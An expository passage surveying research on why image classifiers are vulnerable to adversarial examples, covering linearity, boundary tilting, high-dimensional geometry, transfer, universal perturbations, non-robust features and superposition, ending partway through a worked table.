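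The same sum explains how the fast gradient sign method raised the logistic regression model's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The attack moves every digit's score towards the wrong class by the same amount, $\epsilon m n$. The perturbation depends only on the weights, so the attack can use a single pattern for every digit, adding it to one class and subtracting it from the other.

Deep networks are not linear, so the argument works only if they are nearly linear over the short distance an attack covers. Goodfellow and colleagues cite the design of the networks as a reason to think they are. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. Engineers also tune the older, S-shaped units to stay mostly in their near-linear range, because networks are easier to train that way. Goodfellow and colleagues also cite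 the success of their one-step attack as evidence. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, misclassified 87% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks don't have to be vulnerable. A deep network can in principle keep its output nearly constant around each training picture and still give different pictures different labels, which a linear model cannot do. The paper attributes the vulnerability to ordinary training, which doesn't require a network to learn such a function.

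The premise that networks are nearly linear is only partly true. If a network were linear across the whole perturbation budget, many small steps would achieve no more than one large step, yet the iterative attacks did far better than the fast gradient sign method. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) treat this as evidence against the linear explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

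### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the argument even for linear classifiers. The original score $w \cdot x$ is also a sum of $n$ terms, and they argue that it grows in proportion to $n$ as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. The ratio of the perturbation's effect to the score would then stay constant. A change of 5.9, which is enough to overturn a score of 3, would make little difference to a score of 300.

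They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, interpolating the new pixels and adding slight noise. This gave the classifier 51 times as many inputs. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the training examples, had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. The larger images were no easier to attack. The L2 length of the change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes.

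However, interpolated pixels are nearly copies of their neighbours, so the experiment shows that extra pixels do not increase vulnerability when they add no detail. It does not test higher resolutions that add real detail.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task with 10,000-pixel pictures on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave equal weight to every pixel on the right. To reach its decision boundary from the black class, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and people would also place that picture between the two classes. Linearity and many dimensions are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

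Their own explanation concerns the angle of the decision boundary. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose a classifier receives only two measurements. The first is about 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is within about 0.001 of zero for every animal. If a classifier uses only the first measurement, every animal is about 1 away from the boundary. Another classifier adds 100 times the second measurement to the first. On real animals the extra term is at most about 0.1, so both classifiers get the same animals right, and no test on real animals would reveal the difference. But the second classifier's boundary is about a hundred times closer, so an attacker can change its answer by moving the second measurement by just over 0.01.

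Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting and give a formula for its effect on accuracy. In one of their examples, the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Rotating the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the worst tilting of the decision boundary to overfitting. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions. With little of it, a support vector machine tilts its boundary along directions in which the training images vary little, to correct its last few training errors. With very strong regularisation, it approaches a classifier that picks the class whose average image is nearer to the input. They conclude that proper regularisation can prevent the strongest adversarial examples.

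This conclusion is well supported for linear classifiers but does not carry over easily to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported that general-purpose regularisation, such as randomly switching off units during training, did not make deep networks much less vulnerable. Adversarial training helps, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

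The two explanations are more compatible than Tanay and Griffin's criticism suggests. The sum $\epsilon m n$ is correct for any linear score, but it doesn't explain why a trained classifier would put so much weight on patterns that barely vary between real pictures. One possible reason is overfitting, and another is that some of these faint patterns really help predict the label.

### Concentration of measure

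Other researchers have asked whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable, regardless of how the classifier works. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, which means that points in many high-dimensional spaces tend to lie close to every large set.

A sphere of radius 1 shows how this happens. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so in $n$ dimensions a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.045 in 500. Whichever direction we call north, a point's height above the equator is one of its 500 coordinates, so about 99% of points are within 0.12 of the equator. The northern hemisphere contains half of all points, and extending it 0.12 below the equator brings in nearly all the rest.

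The isoperimetric inequality extends this result to sets of any shape. Among sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a round cap grows the least when widened by a fixed distance. Any set that covers half the sphere is therefore within 0.12 of more than 99% of the sphere's points.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper better known as "Adversarial Spheres", applied this to a classifier's mistakes. The task was to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, with $p$ at least one half, the average distance $d$ from a point to the nearest error satisfies

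$$d \leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $O$ means "up to a constant factor". In 500 dimensions, a classifier with 1% errors has an average distance of at most about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. This limit rises slowly with accuracy, reaching only about 0.21 at an error rate of one in a million.

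Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points. They then ran projected gradient descent, restricted to the sphere, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. All these errors lay on the sphere the data came from, so a boundary that passes close to the data only off the sphere cannot explain them.

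They also compared 60 networks of three designs with the theoretical limit. Each network's errors were about as far away as geometry allows for the number it made, so in this task a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs, and with enough data it reached a perfect solution. With only a million training points, well over half of its 500 coefficients were wrong, but it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution, which links points that are less than a threshold slightly above 1.41 apart. In high dimensions, this links nearly all the points on the inner sphere to one another and leaves those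 on the outer sphere isolated.

Unlike a sphere, which extends equally in every direction, MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a classifier with about the same accuracy to be roughly five times as robust.

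*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes no assumptions about the distribution of pictures. It considers Gaussian noise around a picture instead. The experimenter chooses this noise, so its distribution is known. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet picture when noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each pixel value. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then guarantees that at least half of the copies are within an L2 distance of $2.33\sigma$ of an error. This is very small compared with the length of the noise itself, which is about $388\sigma$. The guarantee does not cover the clean picture at the centre.

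### Theorems about every classifier

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves limits on robustness that apply even to a classifier without errors. It assumes that pictures come from a smooth generative model, which turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into a picture. Smooth means that a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the picture. Because the random numbers concentrate, a short step usually leads from one class's region into another's, and smoothness keeps the resulting change in the picture small. The paper also proves that some perturbations transfer between different accurate classifiers.

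Shafahi and colleagues worked directly with pixel values in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). They treat pictures as points in a cube with $n$ dimensions, each running from 0 to 1. A classifier divides the cube into regions, and they consider a class whose region fills less than half of it. The probability that a random picture from this class is already misclassified, or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\epsilon$, is at least

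$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

$U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly. In that case, at least 99.3% of pictures are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. For an ImageNet picture, a distance of 1 means a typical change of less than one brightness step per value. The result is much weaker for the L-infinity norm, where the bound on the cube guarantees nothing when $n$ is large.

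An evenly spread class would consist almost entirely of pictures of random noise. Photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the cube, so $U$ is enormous. At a distance of 1, the bound is useless once $U$ exceeds about 145.

People seem to be a counterexample. A person who labels pictures also divides the cube into regions, so a theorem about every classifier must cover people too. If photographs were spread evenly enough, nearly all of them would be within a distance of 1 of a picture that people label differently. But people's labels do not seem to change because of differences smaller than a brightness step. Either photographs are not spread evenly enough for the theorem to apply, or people have adversarial examples that nobody has found, since nobody can compute gradients through a human visual system. Salvatore and colleagues allow for the second possibility. They describe human vision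 as far more robust than networks, or at least not fooled by the perturbations that fool networks.

Measurements of real pictures favour the first possibility. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2023 theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal. Under that theorem, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all its pictures lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. A stronger condition, which also requires the classes to be well separated, guarantees that a robust classifier exists.

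To test for localisation, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the pictures of each class in a box aligned with the directions in which those pictures vary. They wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$ and estimated $\lambda$, which averaged 0.80 for a dataset of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels. At that value of $\lambda$, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is informative only for perturbations that typically change every pixel value by at least half of its full range.

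The estimates of $\lambda$ are rough. To get enough data, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made a hundred altered copies of each seed picture, using changes such as flipping, rotating and cropping. Using these copies probably makes the boxes too small. But the attacks in their study typically had a mean squared error (the average of the squared changes) of $10^{-4}$ or less, so the estimate of 0.80 would have to be more than 2,000 times too high for the bound to apply to them.

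So the inevitability theorems do not show that image classifiers must be vulnerable. Localisation does not show that a robust classifier exists either, because its existence also depends on the separation between classes, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images.

### Vulnerability at higher resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested whether pictures with more pixels are easier to attack in practice. They shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, to keep the content the same across sizes. The pictures came from three datasets: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to attribute to their generators. The team trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences, and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each one.

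The table below shows their results for the most robust network at each resolution, converted from mean squared error. Each figure is the perturbation size at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the pictures the network had classified correctly.

| Dataset | Typical change per value, 64 × 64 | Typical change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
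| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At the higher resolution, a much smaller change to each value was enough, though the total L2 length of the change rose. The mean squared error needed fell about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and 23-fold for AI-generated images. It would have stayed the same if extra pixels acted like the copies in Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, and fallen 39-fold, in line with the number of pixels, if a fixed L2 length were enough at every resolution. Real detail therefore seems to make images easier to attack, but by less than the pixel count alone would suggest.

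Resizing may account for part of the trend. One of the four designs used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, which always receives pictures resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The mean squared error needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier on the food pictures nearly halved as the pictures grew from 256 to 400 pixels a side, even though the network's number of inputs stayed the same.

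The team found a similar pattern for targeted attacks, which needed two to four times the mean squared error of untargeted attacks on average. The absolute difference between the two shrank as resolution rose. They also proved that the relative increase in error from choosing a target vanishes as $n$ grows, but the proof assumes a bounded class density, which their own measurements call into question. They leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real pictures or the design of networks.

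### Networks with random weights

A theorem by Daniely and Mehalel, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), suggests that the design of networks is at least part of the explanation. It covers convolutional networks with two classes and random weights, as they are before training. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the network's answer. For most pictures, the length of this step is of the order of the picture's own length divided by $\sqrt{n}$. An earlier paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), had proved that such networks have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance and without showing how to find them.

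The proof has a simple core. Suppose the network's output at a picture is at most $a$ above or below zero, and its gradient there has a length of at least $C$. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The gradient's length then stays above $2C/3$ all the way, so following it for that distance changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

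This is more than $a$, so the output crosses zero and the answer changes. Most of the paper shows that large random networks very probably meet these conditions. The condition that the gradient hardly changes is a precise form of Goodfellow and colleagues' premise that networks are nearly linear over the distance an attack covers.

For an ImageNet picture, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.26%, and for a CIFAR-10 picture it is 1.8%. DeepFool's average perturbations on trained networks were 0.19% of the picture's length for ImageNet and 2.3% for CIFAR-10. The two sets of figures are surprisingly close, but the theorem does not predict DeepFool's results because it leaves out a constant that depends on the network.

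Daniely and Mehalel assume that the network has a fixed number of layers, that the layers do not widen much from one to the next, and that the units respond smoothly, which excludes the ReLU. They also assume random weights, which is a larger limitation because an untrained network's classifications are arbitrary. The theorem shows that a network can be fragile before training, but it does not cover how training affects that fragility.

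### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the dimension that matters is neither that of the picture nor that of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible inputs that the network assigns to the class with more than a chosen confidence, usually 90%:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^n : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats and any pattern of noise that the network confidently labels "cat". Salvatore and colleagues sample it by starting from an image of uniform random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until the probability passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times with fresh noise.

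They then measure how many directions the samples spread into. The covariance matrix of the samples has $n$ eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which give the variance along $n$ perpendicular directions. From these they compute the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three equal variances give a participation ratio of 3. If all the variance is in one direction, the ratio is 1, and variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18 = 2$.

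For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 dimensions. It was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real CIFAR-10 pictures of a single class. On ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for real pictures. CLIP gave similar figures, even for a prompt of meaningless letters.

Salvatore and colleagues infer that a standard network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that every picture is close to it. They illustrate this with a model in which the region is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, the expected squared distance to it from a random picture falls from about 500 to about 50. The trend is right, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, far more than the 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed to give CIFAR-10 pictures a random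 wrong label.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, using published scores for robust accuracy, the share of pictures still classified correctly under strong attack. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise had to move further to reach them. They describe the correlation as clear but give no coefficient. The relationship is uneven, since one network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class.

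The random starting points may account for much of the standard network's figure. A million pictures of uniform noise, with no gradient steps, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If the network labels noise "cat" after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their ratio will also be close to 3,063. The measured 3,060 therefore shows mainly that the "cat" region is close to almost any noise picture, which is nearly a restatement of the network's vulnerability.

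The participation ratio could be very different with another starting point. If the samples began as photographs of dogs, a tiny change would be enough for a standard network to label them "cat", so their participation ratio would probably be close to that of the photographs, about 10. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure from real pictures, but only to measure the distance to the manifold. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely tracked them.

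The starting noise matters less for robust networks. For those with the lowest-dimensional manifolds, samples moved an average squared distance of about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random pictures. The gradient steps had largely replaced the original noise, and a few samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. The drop from 3,060 to 250 therefore reflects a real difference between networks. But when small changes are enough for a network, its samples stay close to the starting noise, so the method itself partly links distance and participation ratio.

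The comparison with human perception is also uneven, because the figure of about 10 describes a collection of photographs, while the network's manifold contains every image the network would assign to the class. People recognise a dog in a grainy picture or a sketch too, and nobody has sampled the full set of images that people would call a dog.

The correlation cannot show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Nearly all of the 18 networks came from attempts to improve robustness, typically through adversarial training. That training could make a network more robust and lower the dimension of its manifolds as a side effect. A direct test would train networks to have low-dimensional manifolds without using adversarial examples, and then attack them. Salvatore and colleagues did not run this test, and they note that none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its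 manifolds.

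## Patterns that classifiers use and people do not see

Perturbations made for one network can also fool another. This is hard to explain if adversarial examples come from accidents of training, such as the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin describe, because the second network should have different accidents.

### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST by testing networks on pictures altered to fool a different network. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the pictures made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the pictures made for the smaller one. Both networks had classified all the original pictures correctly.

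Some of the other figures are less impressive than they look. A heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the pictures made for the smaller network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered pictures.

The networks in the previous test had all been trained on the same digits. To find out whether that mattered, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different architectures, on the first half, and network C, which had the same architecture as A, on the second. They then altered the test digits to fool A and tested all three networks on the altered images.

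| Change to the test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B (same half, different shape) | Errors by C (other half, same shape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Perturbation made for A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same perturbation enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The third row is the most informative. A minimising attack stops as soon as it has crossed A's decision boundary, so there is no reason to expect the result to cross another network's. Going further in the same direction fooled C on 43% of the digits, although C was trained on none of A's pictures. Networks trained on separate samples of digits are therefore vulnerable in some of the same directions, though Szegedy and colleagues did not explain why.

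### Universal perturbations

A perturbation can also work on many different pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that changes a network's label for most pictures:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(C(x+v) \neq C(x)\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

Here $1-\delta$ is the target share of pictures whose labels the pattern should change. The attack starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of training pictures one at a time. If the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the attack uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would change it. It adds this to the pattern and moves the pattern back within the budget. The attack goes through the set repeatedly until it reaches the target share.

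"Universal adversarial perturbations" built patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, with an L-infinity budget of 10 brightness steps, and tested them on the 50,000 validation pictures. On six networks, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels. These figures include labels that were already wrong before the attack. Even a pattern built from 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

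The patterns also transferred between networks. The one made for VGG-19 changed 53.6% to 73.5% of the labels on the other five networks, and across all pairs of networks the share ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the patterns "quasi-imperceptible" and support this with example pictures.

A single pattern is also enough to attack a two-class linear classifier, such as the logistic regression model for 3s and 7s. But a deep network with 1,000 classes has many boundaries, which could in principle run in unrelated directions around different pictures. Since one pattern works on most pictures, the boundaries must have some directions in common. There are many such patterns. When the team reordered the training pictures, they got a new pattern almost perpendicular to the old one.

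The pattern made GoogLeNet assign pictures from most classes to a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guess that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

Training VGG-F on universal patterns made it only slightly more resistant to them. After five more rounds of training, with a universal pattern added to half of the pictures, a new pattern computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before the retraining.

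### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Networks trained on different pictures of the same things still learn from the same kind of picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the weak directions come from this shared source. On their account, ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and classifiers learn to use them.

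They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst perturbation within the budget:

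$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|r\| \leq \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+r)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose a classifier receives two measurements of each animal. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each species. The second averages 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and varies independently of the first within each species. The two measurements are equally useful, since each has a correlation of 0.71 with the label and is enough by itself to classify 84% of animals correctly. The best classifier adds 100 times the second measurement to the first and gets 92% right.

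If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.1, the first feature's correlation with the label falls to 0.64, but the second's falls to −6.4, because the change is ten times the measurement's average size. The best classifier's accuracy drops to almost zero. A classifier that used only the first measurement would still get 82% right.

The tilted classifier in the previous section had the same formula, but its second measurement was unrelated to the label. Here, ignoring the second measurement lowers accuracy by eight percentage points. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor the robust feature.

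### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues could not list the features in a real picture, so they used trained networks to separate them. In their first experiment, they tried to build a training set in which only robust features predict the label.

Ilyas et al. (2019) started with an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations in its last layer before the output, from which it computes its logits. For each training picture $x$, they picked a second picture at random, adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$, and gave it the label of $x$. The adjusted picture now contains whatever the robust network uses to recognise $x$. Its other features come from the randomly chosen picture, so they should have no connection with the label.

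They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. It had good accuracy on the original test pictures and kept a substantial part of that accuracy under attack. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network. A network trained on the resulting pictures also had good ordinary accuracy, but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different design from the one used to make the pictures.

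The experiment shows that robustness depends on the training images as well as the training method. It still required adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network had to select the features.

### Learning from mislabelled pictures

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. It had four steps:

1. Train a standard network on the original pictures.
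2. Choose a wrong label $t$ for every training picture, and add a small perturbation that makes the network answer $t$.
3. Label the altered picture $t$. To a person, the new training set consists of ordinary pictures with wrong labels.
4. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on the original test pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random. In the other, they gave every picture in a given class the same wrong label. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on unaltered test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

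| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content of the training pictures is misleading. If every training picture of a dog is labelled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify dogs in the test set as frogs, and its accuracy will be close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned patterns from the perturbations, and those patterns must also occur in unaltered pictures of frogs.

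Non-robust features offer a simple explanation of transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures will learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. The networks do not need to share any training pictures, because the features occur throughout the whole class of pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation on five network designs. They trained each on the fixed-rule pictures made with one network, a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the perturbations. Five designs are a small sample, but the results could have contradicted the explanation.

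*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment, suggests that people may not use these features because human eyesight is too coarse, or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread over a whole picture. It agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that the features are more than a product of overfitting, since they help predict the labels of new pictures.

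### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

The journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examined the version with random wrong labels. A perturbation towards "frog" might contain faint traces of visible frog features, and a new network could learn these when the labels are random. Goh found that such robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The objection is weaker for the fixed-rule version, where the much stronger visible features all point to the wrong answer.

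Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. He trained one CIFAR-10 network as the target and ten more of the same design from different random starting points. His attack looked for a perturbation that would make the target give a chosen wrong label $t$ while the other ten still gave the correct label $y$:

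$$\min_r \; L(x+r,\, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L_i(x+r,\, y)$$

The first term is the target's loss, and $L_i$ is the loss of one of the other networks. With an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness steps, the attack fooled the target on 98.6% of pictures. Only 0.8% of the successes transferred to a newly trained network not used in the attack. Ordinary projected gradient descent was about as successful against the target, but 52.1% of its examples transferred.

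Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own perturbations. The new network gave the correct label to only 2.5% of the test pictures and the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, to 75.9%. It had learned to classify by the visible content and had learned almost nothing from the perturbations.

Nakkiran also constructed a task without any non-robust patterns. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. When he trained a deep network on 10,000 pictures until it memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. A network that stopped training after one pass through the data was robust. The fragility came entirely from fitting the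 wrong labels, which is close to what Tanay and Griffin had proposed.

Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that a network would still be vulnerable after its bugs were fixed, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They also pointed out that his examples support their account of transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

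They added that networks trained on their fixed-rule pictures learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. Nakkiran's own replication of the original experiment gave mixed results. With L2 perturbations, the new network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one (33.2% against 27.3%), but with L-infinity perturbations it gave the shifted label more often (40.4% against 23.7%). How much a network learns from the perturbations evidently depends on how the attacker makes them.

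Another dispute concerned the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. The tilted classifier's score meets the definition because it predicts the label and a small perturbation can reverse the score, although the classifier's second measurement is meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such mixtures, which they credit Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) with observing. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous for a similar reason. The relabelling experiment is a stricter test than the definition, because if the attack had changed only the meaningless measurement, a new network would have learned to rely on that measurement and then failed on ordinary pictures.

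### Recognisable shapes in perturbations

A perturbation from a single network looks like noise, which is one reason to think that non-robust features mean nothing to people. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that the noise hid recognisable shapes. If each network adds its own noise and captures only part of a shape, averaging the perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and fill in the missing parts.

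One study attacked 200 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each picture per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each picture. For untargeted attacks, the averages showed the outline of the original object with its brightness inverted, such as a negative image of a shark. Adding this negative to the picture lowers the contrast of the features that identify the shark. Targeted attacks tended instead to add features of another class.

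Menn and colleagues rescaled the averaged perturbations to make them visible and asked people which of 20 classes the original picture belonged to. They were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, a network that had not contributed to the averages, was right 56% of the time on the averaged perturbations and 5.5% of the time on perturbations from a single network.

The averaged perturbations were also much stronger. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original pictures correctly. A perturbation made with one network and scaled to 0.02 per value, about five brightness steps, reduced their accuracy to 63.3%, while an averaged one of the same size reduced it to 13.2%. An earlier version of the work, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, reports that random changes of the same size had no effect on the networks' decisions.

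The team then split the perturbations at the object's outline. Changing only the pixels inside the outline lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while changing only the background left it between 60.6% and 69.0%.

These results make it doubtful that networks and people use entirely different patterns. A network responds partly to the shape a person would point to, but is far more sensitive to small changes in it than a person is. However, the method favours that conclusion, because averaging keeps what 270 networks have in common and removes whatever is peculiar to each, including any bugs of the kind Nakkiran constructed. The recognisable shapes are therefore better evidence about the part of a perturbation that transfers than about the noisy remainder that an attack on a single network also uses.

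### Three features in two dimensions

A newer explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A hidden layer with $d$ units produces $d$ activations for each picture, which form a point in a $d$-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each concept a network has learned corresponds to a direction in this space. They also call these concepts features, but the word then refers to something inside the network, whereas non-robust features are properties of the pictures.

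A layer with $d$ activations can have at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most pictures, so overlapping features seldom interfere with each other. Some superposition seems hard to avoid. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 activations.

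If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the layer's activations are the sum of all the $a_i v_i$. To read feature $j$, the network projects this sum onto $v_j$:

$$\text{readout}_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It vanishes if the directions are all at right angles.

A network could represent three features in two dimensions, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. The first two are at right angles, but the third overlaps with both. Each unit of the third feature raises the first readout by 0.6 and lowers the second by 0.8. In this example, the correct answer is the strongest feature, and the network outputs the feature with the highest readout.

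| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strengths | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Original readouts | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Altered strengths | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Altered readouts | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.06 |

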